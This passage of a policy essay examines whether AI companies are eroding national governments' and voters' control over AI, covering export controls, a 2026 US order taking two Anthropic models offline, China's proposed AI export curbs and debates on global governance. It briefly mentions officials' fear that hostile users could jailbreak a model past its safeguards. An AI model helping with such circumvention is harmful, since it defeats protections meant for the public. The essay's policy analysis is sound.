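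Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win nine times in ten when both race or both pause. If the harm from a catastrophe is between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader has less reason to race than the laggard, yet the American government, which leads, talks most about winning. It may think the harm from a catastrophe would be very low, or doubt that its lead is secure.

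### Firms that can move

A company can benefit from the possibility of moving even if it never moves. In 2023 Altman suggested that OpenAI might leave the EU if its rules proved too onerous. In a 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic warned that American developers might have to relocate overseas if the country failed to meet their energy needs, and that authoritarian governments were already courting them. That warning was about electricity, but it puts the same pressure on the government as a complaint about safety law. Such threats are easy to make, but a company that leaves the EU also gives up its customers there.

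While the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Chesterman wrote in Just Security that most states were more wary of regulating too much than too little. He considered this rational for small jurisdictions, which have to follow rules made elsewhere anyway. He also noted that no major jurisdiction had banned general AI, either because the threat did not seem immediate or because a ban might just push the research to another country.

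Even if AI developers do not relocate, their customers can switch to foreign models. In July 2026, Bremmer argued that regulation by one country is ineffective because start-ups already use Chinese models, which are cheaper and increasingly competitive (GZERO Media, *Why AI needs a global referee*, 2026). Switching weakens a government's control over how developers build models more than its control over how people use them at home.

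Firms can also shape the law where they operate. *The Silicon Valley Effect* argues that leading AI companies influence both national rules and treaties to protect their products, and that they experiment on vulnerable people in countries with permissive rules. If that is right, common international rules might not end the problem, because the same companies would lobby the negotiators.

### Knowledge that only developers hold

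Bremmer and Suleyman argue that because companies guard their algorithms and computing power, "they alone understand (most of) what they are creating." They add that many people agree with Senator Cruz, who said in 2023 that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing."

Expertise has also moved into industry. According to Chesterman in Just Security, academic institutions released most machine learning models in 2014, but by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models. When he wrote, around 70 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry, up from about 20 per cent two decades earlier. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, roughly what Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory alone.

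Officials therefore often learn about a model late, and from the company that made it, as Australia did after the Medicare intrusion. They also struggle to judge whether a proposed rule is workable, because the people best placed to advise them work for the companies it would regulate. Bremmer and Suleyman want regulators to have direct access to core AI technology and staff who can understand it.

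The phrase "most of" in their quotation matters. Kim points out that frontier laboratories don't fully understand their own models. This weakens the idea that knowledge gives developers control, but it doesn't help governments, which know even less. The gap is partly a choice, because governments can pay for expertise or require companies to disclose what they know. The argument that influence is eroding is strongest where a government doesn't know enough to ask the right questions.

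### Dependence on a few suppliers

The last mechanism is the slowest. Chesterman writes that a few firms, based in few jurisdictions, hold the main chokepoints in frontier AI: computing power, cloud services, model development and deployment. Large parts of the economy now depend on these firms' success, so a government that restrains them puts growth and savings at risk. The lesson of the 2008 financial crisis was that banks "too big to fail" were too big in the first place, and Chesterman thinks a similar argument applies to technology companies that are too big to regulate.

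Public agencies can also become dependent on AI developers. Chesterman mentions a public dispute in 2026 between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic over Amodei's request that the military not use the company's Claude model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. Many people will sympathise with both conditions, but a private supplier was trying to set them for an elected government. How much a supplier can insist on probably depends on how quickly the agency can replace it.

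Dependence can also cross borders. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* estimates that a country building its digital infrastructure on American chips, cloud platforms and models faces decades of switching costs. The article presents this as a benefit, because ties that are hard to cut may discourage conflict. It also notes that data centres need German switchgear and Japanese fibre-optic cables, so the dependence is partly mutual.

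Some of the control that countries such as Kenya or Brazil lose in this way passes to the US government, which can restrict chip exports, rather than to private companies. Proponents of the erosion argument tend to overlook this.

Citizens are in the weakest position. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman argues that users have an interest in restraint but can't force it on companies, which have the power to limit themselves but no interest in reducing their own profits. He calls this the tragedy of AI governance. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, all the players would welcome a deal they could trust. If the companies don't want restraint at all, inspections won't help, and somebody has to gain leverage over them. Chesterman suggests that organised users might, as privacy campaigners did to a modest extent, and cites the 2023 strike in which Hollywood writers sought to limit the use of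 AI in scriptwriting.

### Developers who ask for rules

One objection is that AI developers have asked governments to regulate them, which companies taking control from governments would be unlikely to do. Altman and Amodei both appealed to the Security Council for common standards. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. In 2023 he had told Congress that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. In September 2026 he published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", which *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) cites.

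Chesterman argues that companies accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals. He suspects that the largest also hope for friendly rules that raise costs for smaller competitors. A more generous explanation, based on the two-country game, is that a company in a race can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still oppose one that binds only itself.

A company trying to entrench itself would favour rules that weigh most heavily on smaller rivals, while a company caught in a race would accept costly rules and outside inspection as long as its competitors faced them too. The 2025 submissions fit Chesterman's suspicion better, since OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government while criticising state laws. The 2026 appeals for common tests and verification look more like the behaviour of companies that want a way out of the race. In either case, these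 requests give governments no influence until governments act on them.

Bremmer and Suleyman would go further and include the companies in the negotiations as signatories, with states keeping a final veto. The Paris Call partly follows this design. Including developers makes it easier to hold them to what they sign, but it also gives them a say in rules that voters have no direct part in writing. Bremmer and Suleyman acknowledge the danger that companies will use their political influence against the public interest.

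### Whether states ever had control

The word "erosion" implies that states once had influence. Most never had influence over how developers build frontier models, so for them the argument describes a failure to gain it.

Those who argue that control is passing to AI developers can reply that governments did control many of the activities AI is now entering. Chesterman observes that AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities that already fall under some jurisdiction, unlike space travel, which opened up new territory. States have long decided who may practise medicine, how a bank may judge a borrower and who may use lethal force. If a model takes over part of these decisions and officials cannot inspect or change how it makes them, the state loses influence it had. The loss would show up more in hospitals, banks and armies than in AI laboratories, and it would grow as people came to rely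 on AI.

The claim that citizens have lost influence is weaker, but there is some historical reason to hope they can gain it. Chesterman draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that people in early industrial societies became better off partly because workers and citizens organised and forced a fairer sharing of the gains. Those workers and citizens gained influence over industrial technology after it arrived.

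The way the East India Company's rule ended complicates the comparison with today's AI developers. After the Indian Rebellion of 1857, Britain concluded that it could no longer leave such power in private hands, and the Government of India Act 1858 transferred the company's territories and armies to the Crown. Chesterman can imagine states similarly taking over AI infrastructure if it became essential enough to national security, but he sees no willingness to have that confrontation now.

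## The case that states still hold the decisive powers

On another reading of the same events, governments have lost little control and are choosing how much of it to use. Developers decide what to build because governments let them, and a government that changed its mind could take those decisions back. Chesterman worries about the companies' power but still calls the powers of states over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and firms "formidable". On this view, influence is moving mostly between states, towards the few that have AI companies or control the supply of chips, and much less from states to firms.

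### The order that took two models offline

The best evidence for this view is an order the US Commerce Department issued on 12 June 2026. It required Anthropic to stop every foreign national, in any country, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, and it did so that day. It had released Fable to hundreds of millions of people. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) describes the order as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

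Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" Fable, meaning get around its safeguards. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the warning came from Amazon. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Bove also mentions a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, so it apparently withdrew the model only because the controls compelled it to.

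The government clearly had the power to block the models, but it is less clear whether it knew of the problem in time. Anthropic says that US officials helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, yet the order came only after the release. The block lasted eighteen days, after which customers got much the same models back. The more lasting change is that officials should see Anthropic's next models earlier, if the company keeps its promise.

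The order also followed little visible procedure, and the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The White House was even less formal with OpenAI, asking it to limit an upcoming model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. This power is strong, but when officials use it this way, developers can't know in advance how to avoid restrictions.

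### Courts, contracts, electricity and secrecy

Anthropic probably obeyed so quickly because its offices, staff and money are within reach of American courts. A government can fine a company on its territory, seize its property or prosecute its managers. It can also demand documents. US investigators demanded them from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, and the European Commission may soon do so too.

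Courts limit governments too, including in emergencies. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court held that the president may not impose tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

Purchasing looks like a weaker power. In March 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, the US Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label it usually keeps for contractors with ties to foreign adversaries. According to NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* (2026), Anthropic sued. An appeals court refused to suspend the label, but another judge blocked a wider ban on government use of Claude. Bove's account of the truce in July lists new security commitments from Anthropic but no change to its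 conditions on military use. The government is a large customer, but a company with enough other customers can hold out against it.

Developers also need land, grid connections and planning permission, which public authorities grant or regulate. Anthropic warned in 2025 that American developers might have to go abroad for electricity, which was also an admission of how much they depend on governments for it. Smaller states have this power too. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

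Governments can act in secret, too. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic only verbal evidence for the June order, and in December the National Security Agency reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Secrecy can help officials act before attackers learn of a weakness, but it also prevents voters from judging whether the officials were right.

### How chip export controls work

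Export licensing is the power with the longest reach. Under a 2018 law, the US president can restrict exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the reason it is controlled and the destination. For each kind of case, BIS announces whether it will presume approval, decide case by case or presume denial. Some lawyers regard a presumption of denial as effectively a ban.

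The controls also cover many goods made abroad. They apply to foreign products with more than a small share of American content and, under the foreign direct product rule, can apply to products that foreign factories make with American technology. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) gives the example of Bosch, a German company that paid a penalty of about $36 million in June 2026 because two of its German subsidiaries had supplied sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei without an American licence.

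Since October 2022 the US government has used these powers against China's AI industry. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) lists four chokepoints in the controls: advanced chips, chipmaking machines, parts for those machines, and chip design software. Controlling chips alone would have encouraged China to make its own, which the controls on machines and software make harder.

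Washington can't restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment alone, because the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron also supply it. Burnham (2026), an analyst at a Washington think tank, complains that both firms still serve Chinese customers. He wants the United States to raise the possibility of using the foreign direct product rule against such sales, with or without Dutch and Japanese consent. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would force allies to adopt comparable controls, according to Capstone's *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*. The Netherlands and Japan have a chokepoint of their own, but are under heavy pressure over how to use it.

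The United States has also loosened its export controls. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second-best AI chip, to China in return for a 25 per cent payment to the US government. The next month BIS began reviewing export applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming denial. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), exporters must certify that American buyers have enough supply, that Chinese orders will not take factory capacity from them, and that the Chinese customers have adequate security. A third party in the United States must also test the chips, which are made in Taiwan, and the government collects its 25 per cent as an import tariff when they arrive.

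This arrangement may be illegal. American law forbids fees in connection with export licences, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service considers both objections arguable but is unsure whether anyone could bring a case. The companies that pay the charge have little reason to sue, because the government might deny them licences if they won. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court, but only to get access to company records. The administration can therefore use a power that it may not legally have, and the question may never be settled unless Congress acts.

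### The Diffusion Rule and its replacement

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and would have set the terms on which nearly all of them could get advanced chips.

| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The US and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted | Generally unrestricted |
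| 2 | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Mexico, Singapore and Switzerland | Capped, with more for data centres that passed a security review | Only from tier 1 companies, to secure facilities |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and about 20 others | Presumed denial | Not allowed |

The cap for a tier 2 country from 2025 to 2027 was 790 million units of "total processing performance", the measure BIS uses, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also required an American firm seeking general authorisation to build data centres abroad to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any single tier 2 country.

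The control on model weights applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, unless the developer had published the weights. It covered such models anywhere in the world if the developer had trained them on controlled chips, so a Brazilian developer could have needed an American licence to export a model it had trained in Brazil. Gibson Dunn describes the aim as making companies develop AI inside a system that the United States and a few allies closely monitor. Tier 2 even included some members of NATO and the EU.

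Nvidia called the AI Diffusion Rule "unprecedented and misguided" (Semafor, *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence*, 2025). On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The older controls on China stayed in place.

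For the next year and a half, American policy was much less systematic. In September 2025 BIS extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Less than two months later it suspended this change, known as the Affiliates Rule, because of trade talks with China.

On 16 November 2026 BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and replaced part of it with a rule on remote access. Chinese companies can't legally buy the best chips, but they can rent computing power from data centres in other countries. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

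Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that if a data centre won't say enough about its customers, the supplier must assume it needs a licence. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get one. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to such customers.

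Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, with an exception for American companies that report what they ship. The Commerce Department says it may impose measures such as import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

The new rule drops the controls on model weights, but the government had never enforced them, and in June 2026 it still used export law to cut off access to two models. Withdrawing a rule doesn't remove the power behind it, which supports the view that governments are choosing when to use their powers.

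The controls have large gaps, however. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which exporters are barred from sending to China. If he is right, the licences raise China's costs and delay its developers but don't keep them from using the best hardware.

### China's controls at home and abroad

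China's laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and recommendation algorithms apply to AI companies, as do its 2023 rules on generative AI. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the industry as operating under a licensing regime, although Beijing dropped the pre-launch licence.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on AI technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the Commerce Ministry keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. In recent years the ministry has mostly added ways of processing rare earths, magnets and battery materials, where China dominates world production. The proposal would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. It would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require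 licences for the other 26.

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the AI technologies that China would ban companies from exporting:

- tools that generate malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems
- models that companies offer as services after training them on the state's "core data"
- high-performance agents for use in critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems
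- some highly accurate systems for detecting deepfakes, where they deal with risks from China's cross-border data

The licence requirement would apply to the core technology of large models trained on "important data", a broad legal category that includes information that could endanger economic or social stability if leaked. Such a model would need a licence if it had at least 2 trillion parameters, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max do, or if it ranked among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. Running it on servers abroad would count as an export. The draft would exempt open-source technology that is already public and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so these provisions would leave open one of their main routes to foreign users.

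The ministry asked for comments by 15 November, but a registration requirement took effect at once. Companies must register exports of any of the 40 technologies, including exports already under way. They must also register if a foreign owner takes control of the technology, which gives officials early notice of any attempt to sell an AI start-up abroad. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such an interim system and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

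*China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (The National, 2026) quotes Leonhard Xu, a consultant, who points out that an export control is usually not an export ban. Wendy Cutler of the Asia Institute thinks the United States will eventually respond with its own restrictions.

These controls fit the second part of the view especially well. Washington has shown that it can cut off foreigners' access to an American model, and Beijing is preparing to decide which Chinese models may be offered abroad. A bank in Jakarta could lose access to a model that its developer would have kept selling.

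### Who has these powers

Very few states have all of these powers. Even the two countries that dominate frontier AI, the United States and China, differ widely in computing power. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked and China about 15 per cent. Chatham House, a British think tank, gives closer figures for investment in 2025, with $98 billion for China and $110 billion for the United States. The American figure covers only private money, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

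The June order shows how this affects other countries. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* reports that Anthropic had been discussing access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, with a handful of Indian organisations but had not yet shared it. Indian users then lost Fable about three days after its release. India's government could not have prevented this under its own laws, because Anthropic switched the model off in America.

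Middle powers can set terms for the use of AI at home and bar products from their markets, and some proposals would have them impose such bans jointly. They can also bargain. Washington presumes approval for most chip exports to the United Arab Emirates, where large data centres are under construction. But an alliance with the United States does not guarantee good terms. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts that the November rule will immediately disrupt Israeli chip designers that do not already have American approval.

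Poorer states have the same legal authority over AI use at home as richer ones but less freedom to exercise it. Chatham House finds that many countries in the global South put access to AI infrastructure, data and computing power ahead of writing their own rules. Worries about access have also made middle powers less keen on strict rules. A government in this position may well fear losing access to an AI product if it passes a demanding law.

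Regulators are also short of money and equipment, so most can't test a frontier model themselves. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

Many governments have responded with "sovereign AI" programmes, which pay for computing power, data or models under national control. India approved about $1.25 billion for its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. Canada promised C$2 billion for domestic computing a month later, and in February 2025 the EU announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies will make $527 billion in capital investments in 2026, or about $1.4 billion a day. India's and Canada's multi-year programmes each equal about a day of that spending, and the EU's fund about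 two weeks.

These programmes can train local experts and build models for languages that American companies neglect. They reduce dependence less than their name suggests, because most of their data centres need American chips. If Brazil builds a national computing centre now, its suppliers will probably need a licence from Washington.

Open-weight models are a cheaper way to insure against losing access to AI. Once a ministry has downloaded one, neither the developer nor a foreign government can switch it off. But the ministry still depends on the developer to publish the next version, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

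### A power that a state is afraid to use

The argument that governments are merely choosing restraint is weaker when a government holds back because it fears the consequences of acting. Such a government still has some influence, but less as those consequences become more severe.

Suppose a new model would do a country 5 units of harm, and blocking it would do 20 through lost investment and foreign retaliation. The government won't block the model, and the developer knows this, so it has no reason to change its plans. If the model would do 30 units of harm, the government would block it, and a developer that expected this would make the model safer first. The same legal power therefore gives a government influence over the most dangerous releases but almost none over less harmful ones. The June order fits this pattern because it concerned attacks on computer systems, which governments take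 very seriously.

If other countries adopt the same rule, investors have fewer places to go and nobody retaliates, so the loss from blocking might fall from 20 to 3. The government would then block even the model that does harm worth 5, although its legal powers have not changed. The best reply for supporters of the erosion argument is to accept that governments still have their powers and argue that shared rules would reduce the losses from using them.

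It also matters whom a government fears. Chatham House reports that the EU has moved away from safety rules and towards competitiveness partly because it fears an American backlash. In that case, Washington gained influence. China gained influence over American policy when BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule during trade talks. Both examples support the claim that influence moves between states. But when Washington avoids regulating its own developers because it fears losing the AI race, the developers gain the freedom to decide, which fits the erosion argument better.

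Washington's lenient treatment of AI developers may reflect strategy more than fear. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, draws on international political economy, the study of how states and markets shape each other. According to this theory, states often prefer relying on powerful companies to constraining them, because the companies add to national power. Reis gives the example of the United States, which preferred to privatise the internet and use it for its own power rather than regulate it together with other countries. If leniency towards AI developers is a similar strategy, the government can abandon it. But Reis also quotes the political economist Susan Strange, who thought that on many crucial issues markets had become "the masters over the governments of states." A government that relies on companies for long enough may lose the ability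 to constrain them.

Developers have commercial reasons to fear government action. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public when the June order arrived, and that investors would worry about a government able to turn off the company's models at any time. This may be why Anthropic offered so much cooperation afterwards. If so, the order will affect its decisions for longer than the eighteen days it lasted.

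### Strong states and weak publics

Even if governments keep control over developers, citizens may not benefit, because AI can strengthen governments against their own people. An earlier essay collection from Chatham House describes AI as an irresistible route to greater power for authoritarian states and warns that it may amplify repression. Reading everyone's messages or watching every street used to take many informants, clerks and police officers, some of whom might refuse. If software does most of this work, a government depends less on their cooperation. The collection does not measure how much AI has already increased repression.

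AI can also make a democratic state more efficient while weakening its citizens' ability to challenge it. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, write that AI systems increasingly affect policing, access to benefits and basic civil liberties. Legal protections such as due process assume that a human official made the decision. If a model recommends cutting off someone's benefits and the official simply accepts it, the person may find nobody who can explain why, which makes an appeal much harder.

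In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, one of the obstacles to using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans was a condition in the company's contract. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes and said that a private company cannot dictate how the government uses technology in a security emergency. Voters can remove a government that misuses such access, but only if they know what it is doing. A clear law on surveillance would protect them better than a supplier's conditions, because the next supplier may not insist on them.

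The people who build these systems can sometimes resist as well. In 2018 Google employees pressured their company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. Reis thinks AI workers still have bargaining power because their skills are scarce, but finds some evidence that they have resisted military work less in recent years.

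## The case that global rules would weaken voters' control

People who make the erosion argument see shared international rules as the remedy. Critics reply that such rules would leave people who worry about unaccountable companies with unaccountable officials as well. The most powerful of these critics is the Trump administration.

### The American position at the United Nations

On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, Arab News reported. The next day Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, explained this position to the Security Council. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*, he said that Americans' representatives would make laws for Americans and that other governments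 should do the same for their own people. He also argued that "you cannot govern a technology you do not understand," according to IPS Journal.

Kratsios (2026) had made the democratic case more fully in New Delhi in February, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He says there that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people "and so it must be local." He describes international efforts as either symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination. He also argues that rules built around speculative risks protect established companies, shut out developing countries, and make tyranny more likely by centralising power in the name of safety.

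The argument about understanding is weaker than the one about locality. Congress doesn't understand frontier models either, so the argument would rule out an American law as easily as a treaty. It is a reason to wait or to hire experts, but not a reason to prefer one level of government over another.

The administration doesn't apply the point about locality consistently. It has tried to pre-empt US states' AI laws, which means overriding them with a national law or order. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*, Kratsios defends this by arguing that a patchwork of state laws favours wealthy companies. But nearly 200 national laws are also a patchwork. Trump puts more weight on the executive than on legislators. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports him writing that the only safeguard AI needs is a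 "high IQ" president.

Kratsios made a similar speech at the UN in September 2025. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, answered that its new bodies were not "top-down power grabs" and that regulation would stay in "sovereign jurisdictions" (*U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* (2025)). Gill was right about those bodies, which can't require anything of anyone. But Kratsios fears that dialogue will "drift towards global governance" (News, *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026)), and such drift can happen. *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik, 2007) defends international institutions, but it lists among the critics' complaints that legal processes abroad can gradually expand a treaty's commitments without a new vote at home.

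### Dahl's doubt

Kratsios could justify stopping at the national level by saying that Americans elect Congress but nobody elects a world legislature. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, developed this argument in *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), concluding that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy."

Dahl (1999), in *The Past and the Future of Democracy*, says that members of a fully democratic association can all participate effectively, have equal votes, get the chance to understand the alternatives, and control what is on the agenda. In a state, nearly all adults must have these rights. Voters would have only indirect influence over an international AI standard. A Norwegian voter, for example, helps elect a parliament, which supports a government, which appoints a delegate, who bargains with delegates from a hundred other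 countries over the instructions to the experts who write the standard. If she dislikes the result, she cannot vote out the people who wrote it.

A later article that disagrees with him, *Can International Organisations Be Democratic?*, sets out three reasons for his view. International bodies have no channels of popular control as effective as those in democratic countries. They can't represent people equally. Their policies also help some countries and hurt others, and the losers will accept this only if they share a political identity with the winners. The General Assembly is an example of the second problem, since Iceland's 400,000 people have one vote there and so do India's 1.4 billion. Votes in proportion to population would fix this, but China and India would together hold about a third of them.

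The article replies that these faults also exist within countries. Dahl himself used "polyarchy" for real political systems, which are only ever partly democratic, and the article proposes judging the UN by the same standard. Dahl's lecture offers another reason for hope. In 1787 most people thought popular government could not work across thirteen American states, yet by the 1830s it plainly did. He asks whether people a century from now will regard national democracy as equally outdated. But popular government on that larger scale needed new institutions, including elected legislatures and political parties, and no proposed AI body has anything like them.

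Keohane and his co-authors have a better answer to Dahl. They point out that governments control most senior appointments to international bodies, that decisions usually need a consensus or a large majority, that national authorities carry them out, and that members can leave. They also argue that such bodies can improve democracy at home by weakening special interests. For example, a parliament might find it easier to resist a developer that threatens to move abroad if the same rule applied there.

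Gartzke and Naoi (2011), in *Multilateralism and Democracy*, think this argument confuses good policy with democracy, which by definition requires representation. They also doubt that international bodies escape special interests. They cite research showing that contributions from financial companies heavily influenced congressional votes on funding for the International Monetary Fund, and that states use foreign aid to buy votes at the UN and the International Whaling Commission. Voters can at least remove a dishonest politician at home.

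Both sides can be right, depending on the rule. Parliaments that agree on a short rule and enforce it themselves lose little control and gain protection from threats to relocate. But Gartzke and Naoi's worries apply in full if parliaments agree on a vague principle and leave officials to fill in the details.

### Rodrik's trilemma

In *A New Trilemma Haunts the World Economy*, the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik recalls an argument about trade that he proposed in 2000. He held that advanced globalisation, the nation-state and mass politics could not coexist, and that societies could have at most two of them. Mitchell's critical account, *The impossibility theorem that beguiles the Left*, quotes Rodrik's reasoning that deep economic integration means removing the costs of doing business across borders, and that nation-states, with their different laws, are a main source of those costs.

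A country therefore has three options. It can accept common rules made above the national level and give up sovereignty. It can keep making its own rules but adopt only those that international business will tolerate, which leaves its voters little to decide. Or it can let voters choose the rules and accept less integration. Rodrik sees the second option in the late nineteenth century and the third in the decades after 1945. In 2000 he expected the nation-state to give way eventually, but in *The Globalization Paradox* (Rodrik, 2011) he argued instead for a leaner global system that puts national democracies first.

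AI services are unusually well integrated across borders, since a developer can sell access to the same model almost everywhere on the same day. Suppose Brazil's voters want strict rules on the safety tests that a model must pass before anyone uses it. Brazil can persuade other countries to adopt the rules, weaken them until developers accept them, or keep them and risk losing access to the model. Kratsios favours national rules, but he also wants other countries to build on American chips and models in what he calls an "open, cooperative AI ecosystem." If Rodrik is right, Kratsios can't fully have both while voters in those countries want different rules.

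The trilemma is less severe for the use of AI than for its development, because a company can fairly cheaply switch off a feature or add a warning in one country but can't train a separate frontier model for each country. It is also less severe if voters act at several levels of government. Project Syndicate's *Democracy Beyond the Nation-State* makes this point about trade, and the same is true of AI. For example, a city could decide whether its police may use face recognition while the country decides how its hospitals use AI.

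### Many regimes that learn from one another

Some people who want international cooperation on AI also oppose a single authority. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) call efforts to consolidate AI governance premature. Altman and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Kerry and colleagues prefer a network of national laws, technical standards bodies, regional groups and summits. They regard the overlap between some of these as an advantage, because it creates natural experiments and lets the rest of the network carry on when one part fails. Their model is the internet, which has no central governing body. They concede that it also spread harmful information widely and that engineers had to add security later.

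The strongest reason for having many regimes is that an early global rule could lock in a mistake everywhere. If each rule written today had a 30 per cent chance of being badly wrong, a single global rule would have the same chance of leaving everyone with a bad rule and no better example to copy. If five regimes wrote their rules independently, the chance that all five were badly wrong would be only about 0.2 per cent. Some current laws, for example, use training-compute thresholds, which miss the gains from extra computation when a model is used. One legislature can amend such a threshold, but changing it in a treaty might require every party's consent.

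However, the chance that at least one of the five rules is wrong is about 83 per cent. This hardly matters if the rules concern AI tutors, because a bad rule harms only the country that wrote it. If they concern models that could help someone design a pathogen, one country's bad rule can endanger all the others, so the high chance of at least one error is a reason for a common rule. In practice, countries copy one another's mistakes, which makes both figures less extreme.

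Kerry and colleagues want the standards bodies in a network to admit more governments and civil society groups, especially from poorer countries, but that would do little to give voters control. A citizen who objected to a standard would still have to find out which of dozens of bodies wrote it, and she couldn't vote for that body's members.

### Who would write the rules

AI developers might write the global rules. Few governments could design the common tests that Altman requested at the Security Council without the companies' help, and whoever chooses a test strongly influences which models pass. Gartzke and Naoi would expect the companies to use that influence. National rules don't remove the problem. In New Delhi, Kratsios announced an American initiative to develop "industry-led" standards for AI agents. But a national legislature can at least overrule such a standard with an ordinary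 law.

Authoritarian governments would also have a say in global rules. In 1999 Dahl counted about 86 democracies among 192 countries, so democracies would have been a minority in any global body that gave each country one vote. China supports a central role for the UN in governing AI. Its own rules on generative AI strictly control content, and criticism of a government might count as a hazard under a shared definition of "safe" AI that China helped write.

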